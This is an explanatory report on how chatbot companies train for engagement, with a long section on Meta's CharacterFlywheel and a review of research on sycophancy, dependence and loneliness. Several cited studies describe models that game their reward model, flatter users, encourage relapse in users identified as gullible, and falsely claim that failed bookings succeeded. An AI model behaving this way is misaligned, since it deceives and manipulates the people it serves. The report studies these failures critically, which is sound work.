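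Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that advertising was one of the projects Altman postponed. This weakens the case that engagement became a goal at OpenAI because of ads. The company was tracking return visits almost three years before it showed an ad, and when it had to choose between popularity and advertising that December, it chose popularity. Other pressures are enough to explain the focus on engagement. OpenAI had signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, its $500 billion valuation had risen with its number of users, and it needed subscribers to stay. ChatGPT also missed the company's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

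The postponed project shows, however, that OpenAI was already preparing to sell ads in 2025. Fidji Simo, who was in charge of its products, was a former Meta executive. Investors who paid for a huge daily audience may well have been considering what advertisers would one day pay to reach it. OpenAI's interest in daily use up to December 2025 therefore could not have come from advertising revenue, but it could have come from the expectation of that revenue.

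## How Meta trained chatbots to raise engagement, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI has not published how heavily its training weighs what users like, but Meta has been more open about some of its chatbots. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta engineers built 15 successive versions of a language model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, aiming mainly for engagement rather than usefulness. They described the process, called CharacterFlywheel, in a March 2026 technical report.

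The characters are a form of entertainment. When Meta (2024) launched AI Studio, the tool for making them, its examples included a cooking teacher and a dog that offers positive affirmations. People use general assistants such as ChatGPT for many other tasks, so results from the characters may not apply to those assistants.

### Keeping the user talking

Chai Research, whose app offers artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, used a simpler form of the approach before Meta did. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described it in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They labelled each chatbot reply in past conversations 1 if the user kept writing afterwards and 0 if the conversation ended there, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was good. They then trained a reward model, which scores replies, to predict the label. The chatbot drafted four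 replies to every message, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

The company tested several such reward models on new users for 30 days. Picking replies that would keep the conversation going made conversations 24 per cent longer and raised the share of users still active on day 30 by 12 per cent. Picking replies that users would not ask the chatbot to redo lengthened conversations by only 4 per cent, but raised the share still active by 25 per cent. The experiment shows that staying longer and coming back are different things, as OpenAI has argued in defence of counting return visits, and that a company can train for either.

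### One turn of the flywheel

Return visits are hard to train on directly because a person may reopen the app for reasons unrelated to what a character wrote the day before. Meta's engineers therefore used proxies that they could calculate for a single reply.

Meta began with conversations from real users and internal testers, and filtered them to remove unsafe material and identifying details. Annotators then chatted with the characters. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the better one, judging mainly by how engaging it was. They also marked replies that broke a character's instructions, and rewrote some of them.

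These choices trained the reward models. The standard way to learn from such pairs is to minimise this quantity, called the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −ln σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y*⁺ is the reply the annotator preferred, *y*⁻ is the other reply, and *r* is the reward model's score. The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the annotator would prefer *y*⁺. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choice the annotator made.

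Suppose a user tells a character that she had a bad day at work. The character could reply "That sounds rough" or ask what her boss did this time, and the annotator prefers the question. If the reward model gives the question 1.2 and the sympathy 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If it reverses the scores, the probability is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17, and training corrects the scores more than twice as strongly as in the first case. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score replies that no annotator has seen. The formula works for any kind of preference, so the scores measure whatever the annotators were looking for.

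People often disagree about what is engaging. When all three annotators agreed, Meta's reward models picked the same reply 71 to 73 per cent of the time. The models matched a single annotator chosen at random only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The models also went out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 was right 50.3 per cent of the time on live-chat comparisons collected in October, which is one reason the engineers had to keep repeating the cycle.

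Other models predicted user signals, including whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. The engineers used these predictions to help select training examples. For each prompt, a language model wrote several replies, the scoring models ranked them, and the engineers kept the top-ranked reply if its score passed a threshold.

Meta's engineers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, the company's own language model, on the selected replies, mixed with examples for safety, image generation and general skills. A short round of training on further preference pairs then fixed urgent safety and style problems. Finally, the engineers used reinforcement learning on real prompts, with scores from the reward models and a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. They tried two algorithms for this and kept the one that produced 1.5 per cent more engagement.

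Finally they ran an A/B test, typically giving the new version to 10 per cent of traffic and the current version to another 10 per cent, and compared the two groups' engagement over seven days. They then repeated the process with new conversations.

### What the tests found

Meta used two measures of success. For *engagement breadth*, the engineers recorded whether each user engaged at all in each period of the test, such as a day, then averaged over the periods and the users. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of engagement, such as the number of messages sent, among users who engaged at least once:

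breadth = average share of days on which a user is active

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users with any engagement

Breadth is close to a count of daily active users. If people in the test use the characters on two days out of seven on average, breadth is 29 per cent, and a gain of 8.8 per cent raises the average to about 2.2 days. Depth is closer to time spent, though it doesn't count minutes. Depth alone can also mislead. If three users send 10, 20 and 60 messages, depth is 30. If the new version drives away the user who sent 10, depth rises to 40 although nobody is writing more.

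Meta deployed eight versions in the public product after its launch in July 2024. The table compares each with the version then in use and marks the result "unclear" where the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero.

| Version | Release | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.4% (unclear) | +3.5% (unclear) |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% (unclear) |
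| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.05% (unclear) | −2.9% |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.4% (unclear) | +5.0% |

Meta counts seven of the eight versions as improvements. Seven were above zero on each measure, but the exception was V8 for breadth and V12 for depth. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 clearly raised both. The largest gains, 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth, came from different versions.

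Because Meta assigned users at random, these tests are good evidence that the new models caused the changes. If the gains had all lasted and compounded, the eight versions together would have raised breadth by about 20 per cent and depth by about 75 per cent. Those totals are probably too high, since a seven-day test can't distinguish a lasting habit from curiosity about something new. Meta did not publish the underlying numbers of users or messages.

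Some of the engagement came from a better product. On a hard set of test conversations, the engineers cut the rate at which characters failed to answer Hindi speakers in Hindi from 75 to 1.5 per cent. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent between V2 and V8, so characters more often behaved as the people who designed them had asked. Other gains are harder to classify as product improvements. V10 could send a picture without being asked when one was likely to enrich the conversation, and Meta credits this with much of that version's improvement.

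Meta also reports that general instruction-following rose from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent on a standard test called IFEval. The Llama 3 model that Meta used for comparison scored 87.5 per cent, so the rise repaired a weakness in the early versions rather than adding a benefit from engagement training. V7, the last version before launch, was also worse than the Llama model at difficult maths, with 50.5 per cent against 68.0, and on one of the two coding tests, with 66.6 per cent against 86.0. Those losses matter less in a character than in an assistant that people use for homework or work.

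### When the score rose and engagement fell

V12 shows that the method can fail even by its own standard. A reward model trained on user conversations scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual range of 50 to 65 per cent. But a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored V12's replies higher only 43.7 per cent of the time, and real users sent fewer messages. V12 had learned to score well with one reward model in ways that did not appeal to people. Engineers call this overfitting, or reward hacking when a model exploits a flaw in its reward.

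Meta's engineers then decided that a new version should win no more than 65 per cent of comparisons under the reward model, and ideally about 60 per cent. They write that V13 to V15 kept to this limit, but V14's win rate in their own results was 68.1 per cent. V14 also had the largest gain in breadth of any version. A high win rate may be a useful warning, but it is evidently not enough by itself to distinguish good versions from bad ones.

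Meta's engineers trusted user signals even less. People often give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. People also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so the model also favours flattery. The engineers compared this with the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They judged such predictions unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and used them only as extra scores when selecting examples. The annotators' preferences remained the main reward.

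### Training Meta AI on hearts

Other researchers at Meta did use a user signal as a direct reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model behind Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to attract "Love" reactions, the heart that a user can add to a reply. They chose this signal partly because it was linked to return visits. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and people who already like a product may give more hearts.

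The reward gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand, so a 28 per cent increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. To get the extra 28, the researchers accepted a 16 per cent fall in helpfulness, as measured by their own annotator-trained model. The paper's introduction says that helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with that fall.

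The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version that weighted hearts most heavily also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart as they leave. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is nearly the opposite of what Chai rewarded. Training on user signals can therefore make a chatbot prolong conversations or cut them short, depending on which signal the company picks.

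### No measure of wellbeing

Meta's engineers did not measure the wellbeing of the people who talked to the characters. Their full table of results covers engagement, preferences, style, refusals, language and standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but not loneliness, dependence or whether users felt their time was well spent. The engineers cite research on chatbots and emotional wellbeing, so they knew others had tried to measure such things.

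Meta did have safety checks. Automatic classifiers screened new characters, users' prompts and the model's replies, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. Each new model also had to pass automated tests and a review by testers who tried to get unsafe replies from it. These checks were for harmful content, so a character could pass them with every message and still take up most of a lonely person's evenings. The limitations the engineers acknowledge at the end of their report are technical, such as the difficulty of detecting reward hacking and of training on whole conversations.

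After V12, the engineers worked hard to keep their reward model accurate at predicting engagement, but they reported no comparable effort to find out whether engagement reflected what was good for users. The missing data are not evidence that anyone was harmed, and some people may well have been happier for the chatbots' company.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether chatbots encourage harmful intimacy, dependence or prolonged use, built with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. It consists of 969 opening messages adapted from real conversations and 3,147 checks on the replies. Chatbots failed these checks more often in longer conversations than in their first replies. A company could run a test like this before each release, although it examines only what the chatbot writes, not how users fare.

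Common Sense Media (2025) tested Meta AI and its companions, which were open to 13-year-olds, and found that they would discuss self-harm and pretend to be real people. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. Its tests can't show whether engagement training caused these responses. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its characters worldwide while it developed a version for them (Diallo, 2026). In August 2026 it stopped letting people create or edit characters, but existing ones remained active.

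### From choosing posts to writing replies

Han and colleagues write that their method draws on the long history of recommendation systems that learn from clicks and likes, such as Facebook's. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), a feed ranker uses data on how people similar to the user engaged with similar posts. Meta's reward models predict how an annotator or user would respond to a chatbot's reply. In both cases, engineers turn past behaviour or judgements into a score, favour whatever scores highest, run an A/B test and repeat.

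They also share the weakness of relying on clicks and similar signals, which disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026). Meta's *Ranking and content* explains that the company surveys people about whether a post was "worth your time" and uses their answers to help order Facebook's feed. This is a partial remedy, and the character project did not report using it.

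The biggest difference is where the content comes from. A recommender can only choose from its catalogue, a limit that *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) proposes to remove. Facebook's 2018 ranking change rewarded angry posts, but people still had to write them. Political parties adapted, but each had to notice the change and decide to respond. Training a chatbot changes the writing directly. The unwanted goodbyes came from Meta's own model, and a pattern like this reaches every user of a new version at once.

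Training can also change people's choices by making a model's wording more persuasive, whereas a social media feed can select posts but can't rewrite them. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained language models to write product descriptions that would get simulated customers to buy, and the models also became better at persuading real people.

A feed is more personal in that it makes a separate prediction for each user, so one person's taste for celebrity gossip mostly affects that person's feed. Meta's characters adapt to the conversation and to their instructions, but the same trained model serves everyone. Preferences that are common in the training data affect everyone's replies, so the choice of data matters a great deal. When the engineers tried selecting prompts on which the model had low average scores, role-play and romantic conversations turned up four times too often.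 They switched to prompts on which the scores varied widely from one reply to the next.

Engagement ranking in feeds is easier to avoid and to study than engagement training in chatbots. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists controls that let users ask for less of something or see the newest posts first. Milli and colleagues compared ranking algorithms with chronological feeds on Twitter, and Guess and colleagues did the same on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who designs a chatbot character can set its tone and personality but can't switch off the underlying training. Outsiders can't compare the chatbot with the same model before engagement training unless the company lets them.

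Chatbots have some advantages over feeds for the user. A person can tell a character to be blunter or to stop asking questions, and it may well comply, whereas someone using a feed has to adjust it by clicking. Meta's reinforcement learning also rewarded one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation held fixed, so it did not directly train the model to plan how to keep someone for weeks, though the A/B tests still favoured versions that brought people back.

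The two technologies are also merging. X's feed now ranks posts with a model adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's xAI, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026) combines recommendation with the generation of personalised videos, so a feed need not rely on videos people have already made. A company could then train the video model on viewers' reactions, much as Meta trained the models behind its characters.

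## What experiments found about flattery, heavy use and dependence

Meta's engineers measured whether people used the company's characters more, but not how the extra use affected users. Critics of engagement training argue that training on users' approval makes a chatbot flatter people, that flattery makes them use it more, and that heavier use harms some of them. Researchers have tested each step, mostly on different models and different people, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

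### From approval to flattery

OpenAI's HH update and Meta's experiment with hearts suggest that training on approval can make a real product worse. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how much worse it could get if a company kept training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so other language models played the users and rated the replies.

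The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers then trained it to write more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down. They tried four kinds of conversation. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. In another, users asked for a travel booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The other two dealt with political opinions and with whether to try something harmful for the first time.

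The model behaved well in most of these conversations at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and theft, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, and agreeing with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family changed in the same way.

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions of themselves and encouraged them to relapse, while it gave proper advice to nearly everyone else. Some of the descriptions clearly implied that the person was gullible or too dependent on the therapist, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed those hints.

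A company could easily miss a fault like this, because the retrained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When 2 per cent of users were affected, any difference disappeared. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the retrained model stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip.

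The experiment's main limit is that the researchers designed the conversations so that bad replies would earn good ratings. The results show what training does when some users reward harmful replies, but not how often real users reward them. Companies also combine user approval with other signals, as OpenAI does.

A newer test, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used a reward model closer to those that companies train with. Mrinank Sharma worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, until he resigned. The researchers had a model write 360 conversations that invite a bad reply, for example by asking Claude to make a moral judgement for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best.

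Anthropic's reward model picked draft replies that take over the user's judgement about as often as chance would. If 40 per cent of the drafts did this, for example, it would pick one about 40 per cent of the time. A reward model that favoured such replies would pick them much more often, and one that penalised them would pick them much less often. Anthropic's therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged these replies in Claude. This result is milder than the one from simulated thumbs ratings, and it suggests that a reward model trained for several qualities can avoid the worst effects. However, it covers only one company and artificial prompts, and taking over someone's judgement is not quite the same as flattering them.

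### From flattery to the wish to return

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how much chatbots flatter people and how the flattery affects them. The 11 models tested approved of what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

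These rates have limitations. On the Reddit posts, the models had to give a bare verdict, without the hedging an ordinary reply could include. On general advice questions, the researchers counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which made up less than a third of a typical model's replies. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The measurements can't establish whether training on approval caused the flattery, since models could also pick it up from the text used in their initial training.

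The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference the flattering version made, in points on seven-point scales.

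| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Likelihood of returning for similar advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. In an exploratory analysis of messages written to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of participants who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted their source more and often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". A colder tone made no difference to their judgement of the conflict. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered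 trust in it but did not weaken its effect on that judgement.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattery alone, because it was between a flattering chatbot and a critical one. In the live chat described in their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". If flattery raised people's belief that they were right by half a point and criticism lowered it by half a point, the table would show a difference of one point. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

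The last column also shows what people said they would do, right after one conversation. Some might prefer a flattering chatbot at first and tire of it within a month. Evidence of what people did comes mostly from inside companies. OpenAI's HH update is the clearest case, though flattery may not explain all of the rise in return visits, since the update changed other things too.

### What Claude's users approved of

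In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues also examined 1.5 million real conversations, using an automated system that sorted them without exposing the raw text. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe false things or to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. They called this "disempowerment potential" because in most cases they could see only the risk, not what the person did next.

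Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. It usually arose through flattery, for example when Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution or their claims to a grand spiritual identity. Claude rarely made things up outright. In other conversations, Claude wrote complete messages for people to send to partners and relatives. Some people sent them and regretted it, writing afterwards that "it wasn't me".

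The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average, whichever of the three risks they involved. So did conversations in which someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. But conversations in which someone had acted on Claude's words against their own values, often with signs of regret, got a thumbs-up much less often than average.

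The difference probably depends on what people know when they give the rating. People who have come to believe something false approve because they don't know it is false. People who have sent a message and lost a friend know the outcome and disapprove, but they can report it only if they return to the conversation.

Few people rate conversations, and those who do may differ from other users. The ratings also can't show how the same people would have rated a franker reply. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a conversation, but it is weaker evidence of heavier use than a return visit. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during 2025, particularly after May, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers could not tell whether it rose because the models, the users or the kind of people leaving ratings had changed.

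### A month with ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on heavy use comes from joint work by OpenAI and MIT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,076 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. They included 1,743 "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 voice mode users on at least one day. The other 2,333 were a random sample of voice mode users.

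The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to see ChatGPT as a friend and to be upset when its voice or personality changed, but most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. The survey may have missed some of the most attached users because it was an optional pop-up on the website, and voice mode had started on phones. An automated analysis of over three million conversations found more emotional content in those of power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of it.

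The companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, was an experiment. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Emotional dependence had the strongest association with use, with a coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 on a four-point scale for loneliness. Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end. The average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, so the trial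 provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Some of the results differed from what the critics expected. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who used the expressive voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. These advantages shrank as daily use rose, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topic.

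People also spent more time with the chatbot when it had a voice. Those using text averaged 4.4 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive voice. Because the researchers assigned the voices at random, this is good evidence that a product's design can raise use, although speaking may simply take longer than typing. The difference also complicates comparisons between people with equal use. Six minutes a day is typical for the expressive voice group, but someone who types for that long has chosen to do more than most of the text group. Comparing the two therefore loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

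### Why heavy users might be lonelier anyway

Fang and colleagues assigned the voices and topics at random, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Their finding about heavy use is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot for longer, or something else may cause both.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start solves only part of this problem. In an invented example, 1,000 people begin a trial with a loneliness score of 2.2. During the month, 100 of them go through a break-up, which raises their score to 2.8, and 60 of those 100 start using the chatbot heavily. The other 900 stay at 2.2, and 40 of them become heavy users. At the end, the heavy users average 2.56 and everyone else averages 2.23. The chatbot caused none of this difference, but adjusting for starting loneliness doesn't remove it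 because everyone started with the same score.

The questionnaires may also explain part of the link between use and dependence. The researchers' scale for "problematic use" asks about excessive and compulsive use, so people who use a chatbot a lot will tend to score higher whether or not their lives are getting worse.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less after four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomly vary how much people use chatbots, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did with social media when they paid people to spend less time on it.

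Press coverage can blur this distinction. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a Fortune overview of the research, has a headline saying that chatbots won't cure loneliness. Its photo caption makes the much stronger claim that the research "indicates it increases loneliness".

### Comfort and distress among companion users

People who seek out AI companions may differ from the volunteers in the ChatGPT trial, most of whom had never used one. In August 2026, Nature Human Behaviour published *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a study of such users by Stanford researchers. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which appears to be an earlier version, draws on a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Of these users, 244 also donated their chats, totaling 413,509 messages.

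According to Stanford University (2026), intense chatbot users who were proud of their use or found it meaningful had good well-being scores. But intense use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends and relatives around them, especially if they mainly wanted companionship from the chatbot. People who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with the chatbot also tended to have lower well-being.

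The finding about disclosure surprised the researchers, because confiding in other people usually goes with feeling better. They suggest the difference is that a chatbot can't confide in return as a friend would. That may be right, but people in distress also have more painful things to disclose, and a survey can't separate the two explanations. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests causation, which this kind of study can't establish.

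Shorter studies have had more favourable results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports several studies in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In one week-long study, people felt less lonely after each use. Feeling heard was an important reason for the effect, and people underestimated how much the conversations would help.

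Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland followed companion users' mental health and social lives over two years. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, they too found comfort in the short term, but also signs that people could drift away from important relationships. Both can be true, because a person could feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier after a year if the conversations replaced evenings with friends. For someone who would otherwise have spent those evenings alone, the same conversations might simply help. Studies that average over both kinds of people can find little effect even if some are doing much better and others much worse.

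### How much of this holds for current models

Several kinds of evidence now support the claim that training on approval can produce flattery. It is harder to tell whether it still does so in current chatbots. The most recent direct evidence, the test of Anthropic's reward model, showed no strong push toward or away from flattery.

There is good evidence that flattery makes people intend to return to a chatbot, but weaker evidence that it makes them do so. Cheng and colleagues ran their live chat on GPT-4o, which has since been retired. They told the model to flatter, though, and people would probably respond in much the same way to any chatbot that flattered them as much. The month-long trial also used GPT-4o, but its results depended on how that model behaved in open conversation, so they are a less reliable guide to newer models.

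The claim that heavy use harms people is the least certain. It is plausible for isolated people who use a chatbot as a substitute for company, but the studies of heavy use can't show that the use came before the harm.

The best evidence of harm comes from brief use. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single flattering reply or conversation made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise than people who received criticism. Break reminders and time limits may help people who can't stop talking to a chatbot, but they wouldn't help someone who asks it one question about a quarrel and gets a flattering answer.

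## February 2026: Zoë Hitzig's resignation and her argument

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on Monday 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. Her New York Times essay appeared that Wednesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She worried mainly about what OpenAI might do with everything people had told ChatGPT once advertisers were paying for users' attention. She could hardly blame advertising for the chatbot's flattery, which began long before the ads.

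Olson (2026) compared ChatGPT with Facebook before Hitzig did. In *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, published on 20 January, Olson pointed out that OpenAI burned through about $8 billion in 2025 and that Sam Altman had once called ads a last resort. A week later the University of Sydney (2026) published a commentary on whether OpenAI's voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to its business. Hitzig had worked inside the company, and she also proposed remedies.

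### An economist of privacy

Hitzig received her doctorate in economics from Harvard in 2023, specialising in privacy, transparency and algorithms in markets. She is also a poet with two published collections, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI and the Concentration of Power*. One paper on her Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy profile is about running auctions that protect bidders' privacy. While she worked at OpenAI, she also held a research post at Harvard as a Junior Fellow.

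She writes that at OpenAI she helped shape how the company built and priced its models, and guided early safety policies. Her work on pricing concerned who pays for AI, a problem that advertising is supposed to help solve. She does not say that she worked on the ads, and her essay cites no confidential documents. In an interview before the essay came out, she had already discussed where the incentives of companies and users can diverge, according to the notes to The Intelligence Horizon's *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here’s What She Told Us Weeks Before*.

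### The argument in steps

The essay, in DT Next's reprint, comes down to five premises:

1. People told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda.
2. Advertising built on those confidences could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent.
3. OpenAI's first ads will probably follow its rules, but the revenue will give the company strong incentives to override them later.
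4. Facebook's early promises about data and voting eroded gradually under incentives like these.
5. At OpenAI the erosion may already have begun, because the company reportedly optimises for daily active users.

Hitzig writes that ads are not immoral or unethical, that AI is expensive to run, and that advertising revenue can help people who could never afford the top subscriptions, which cost $200 to $250 a month. She does not conclude that OpenAI should drop ads, but she wants arrangements that keep AI widely available while limiting a company's incentive to profile and manipulate its users. She also does not claim that OpenAI had broken its advertising rules. The test was only days old, and she expected it to comply.

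Some of the coverage was less careful. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* accused OpenAI of "speedrunning" Facebook's history of promising privacy and then taking it away, presenting her prediction as something that had already happened. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, makes the dispute sound like a question of character. Distrust is part of it, but her argument about incentives would also apply to well-meaning managers, who might relax one rule to meet a quarterly target and whose successors might relax another.

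### What she observed, what she had read and what she predicted

Hitzig observes that people confide in ChatGPT, and she knows the evidence well. She was one of the economists who wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of a sample of conversations. The study reported that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. Only 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and another 5.7 per cent were about health, fitness, beauty or self-care.

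Those percentages make the "archive of human candor" in her essay sound smaller than it is. Of 18 billion weekly messages, 1.9 per cent is about 340 million. The study also sorted messages by purpose, so a request to soften an email to an estranged brother could count as writing. An advertiser looking for people with a particular fear doesn't need them to mention it often.

Her explanation of why people confide is less well supported. People also type their symptoms into Google, which has carried ads since 2000, so they may confide in whatever seems useful and private at the time. But a search is usually a few words long, while a chatbot asks follow-up questions that draw out more detail. Many ChatGPT users also confided in it before OpenAI announced any ads, so they could not have taken ads into account, whatever they believed about the chatbot's agenda.

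Hitzig acknowledges that her claim about daily active users comes from other people's reporting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had described the October 2025 memo that set a daily-user goal. She adds her own inference that OpenAI was "likely" pursuing daily use by making the model more flattering. The release of the flattering HH update gives this inference some support, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the release is poor evidence of a standing policy to flatter.

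The memo is even weaker evidence that OpenAI's advertising principles were eroding. Hitzig paraphrases those principles as ruling out optimising engagement "solely to generate more advertising revenue", but the daily-user goal predates the ads and counts visits rather than time spent or ad revenue.

She could have made a stronger complaint about the word "solely". A rule with that word would let OpenAI defend almost any attempt to raise engagement by naming another purpose, such as keeping subscribers, so it would protect users very little.

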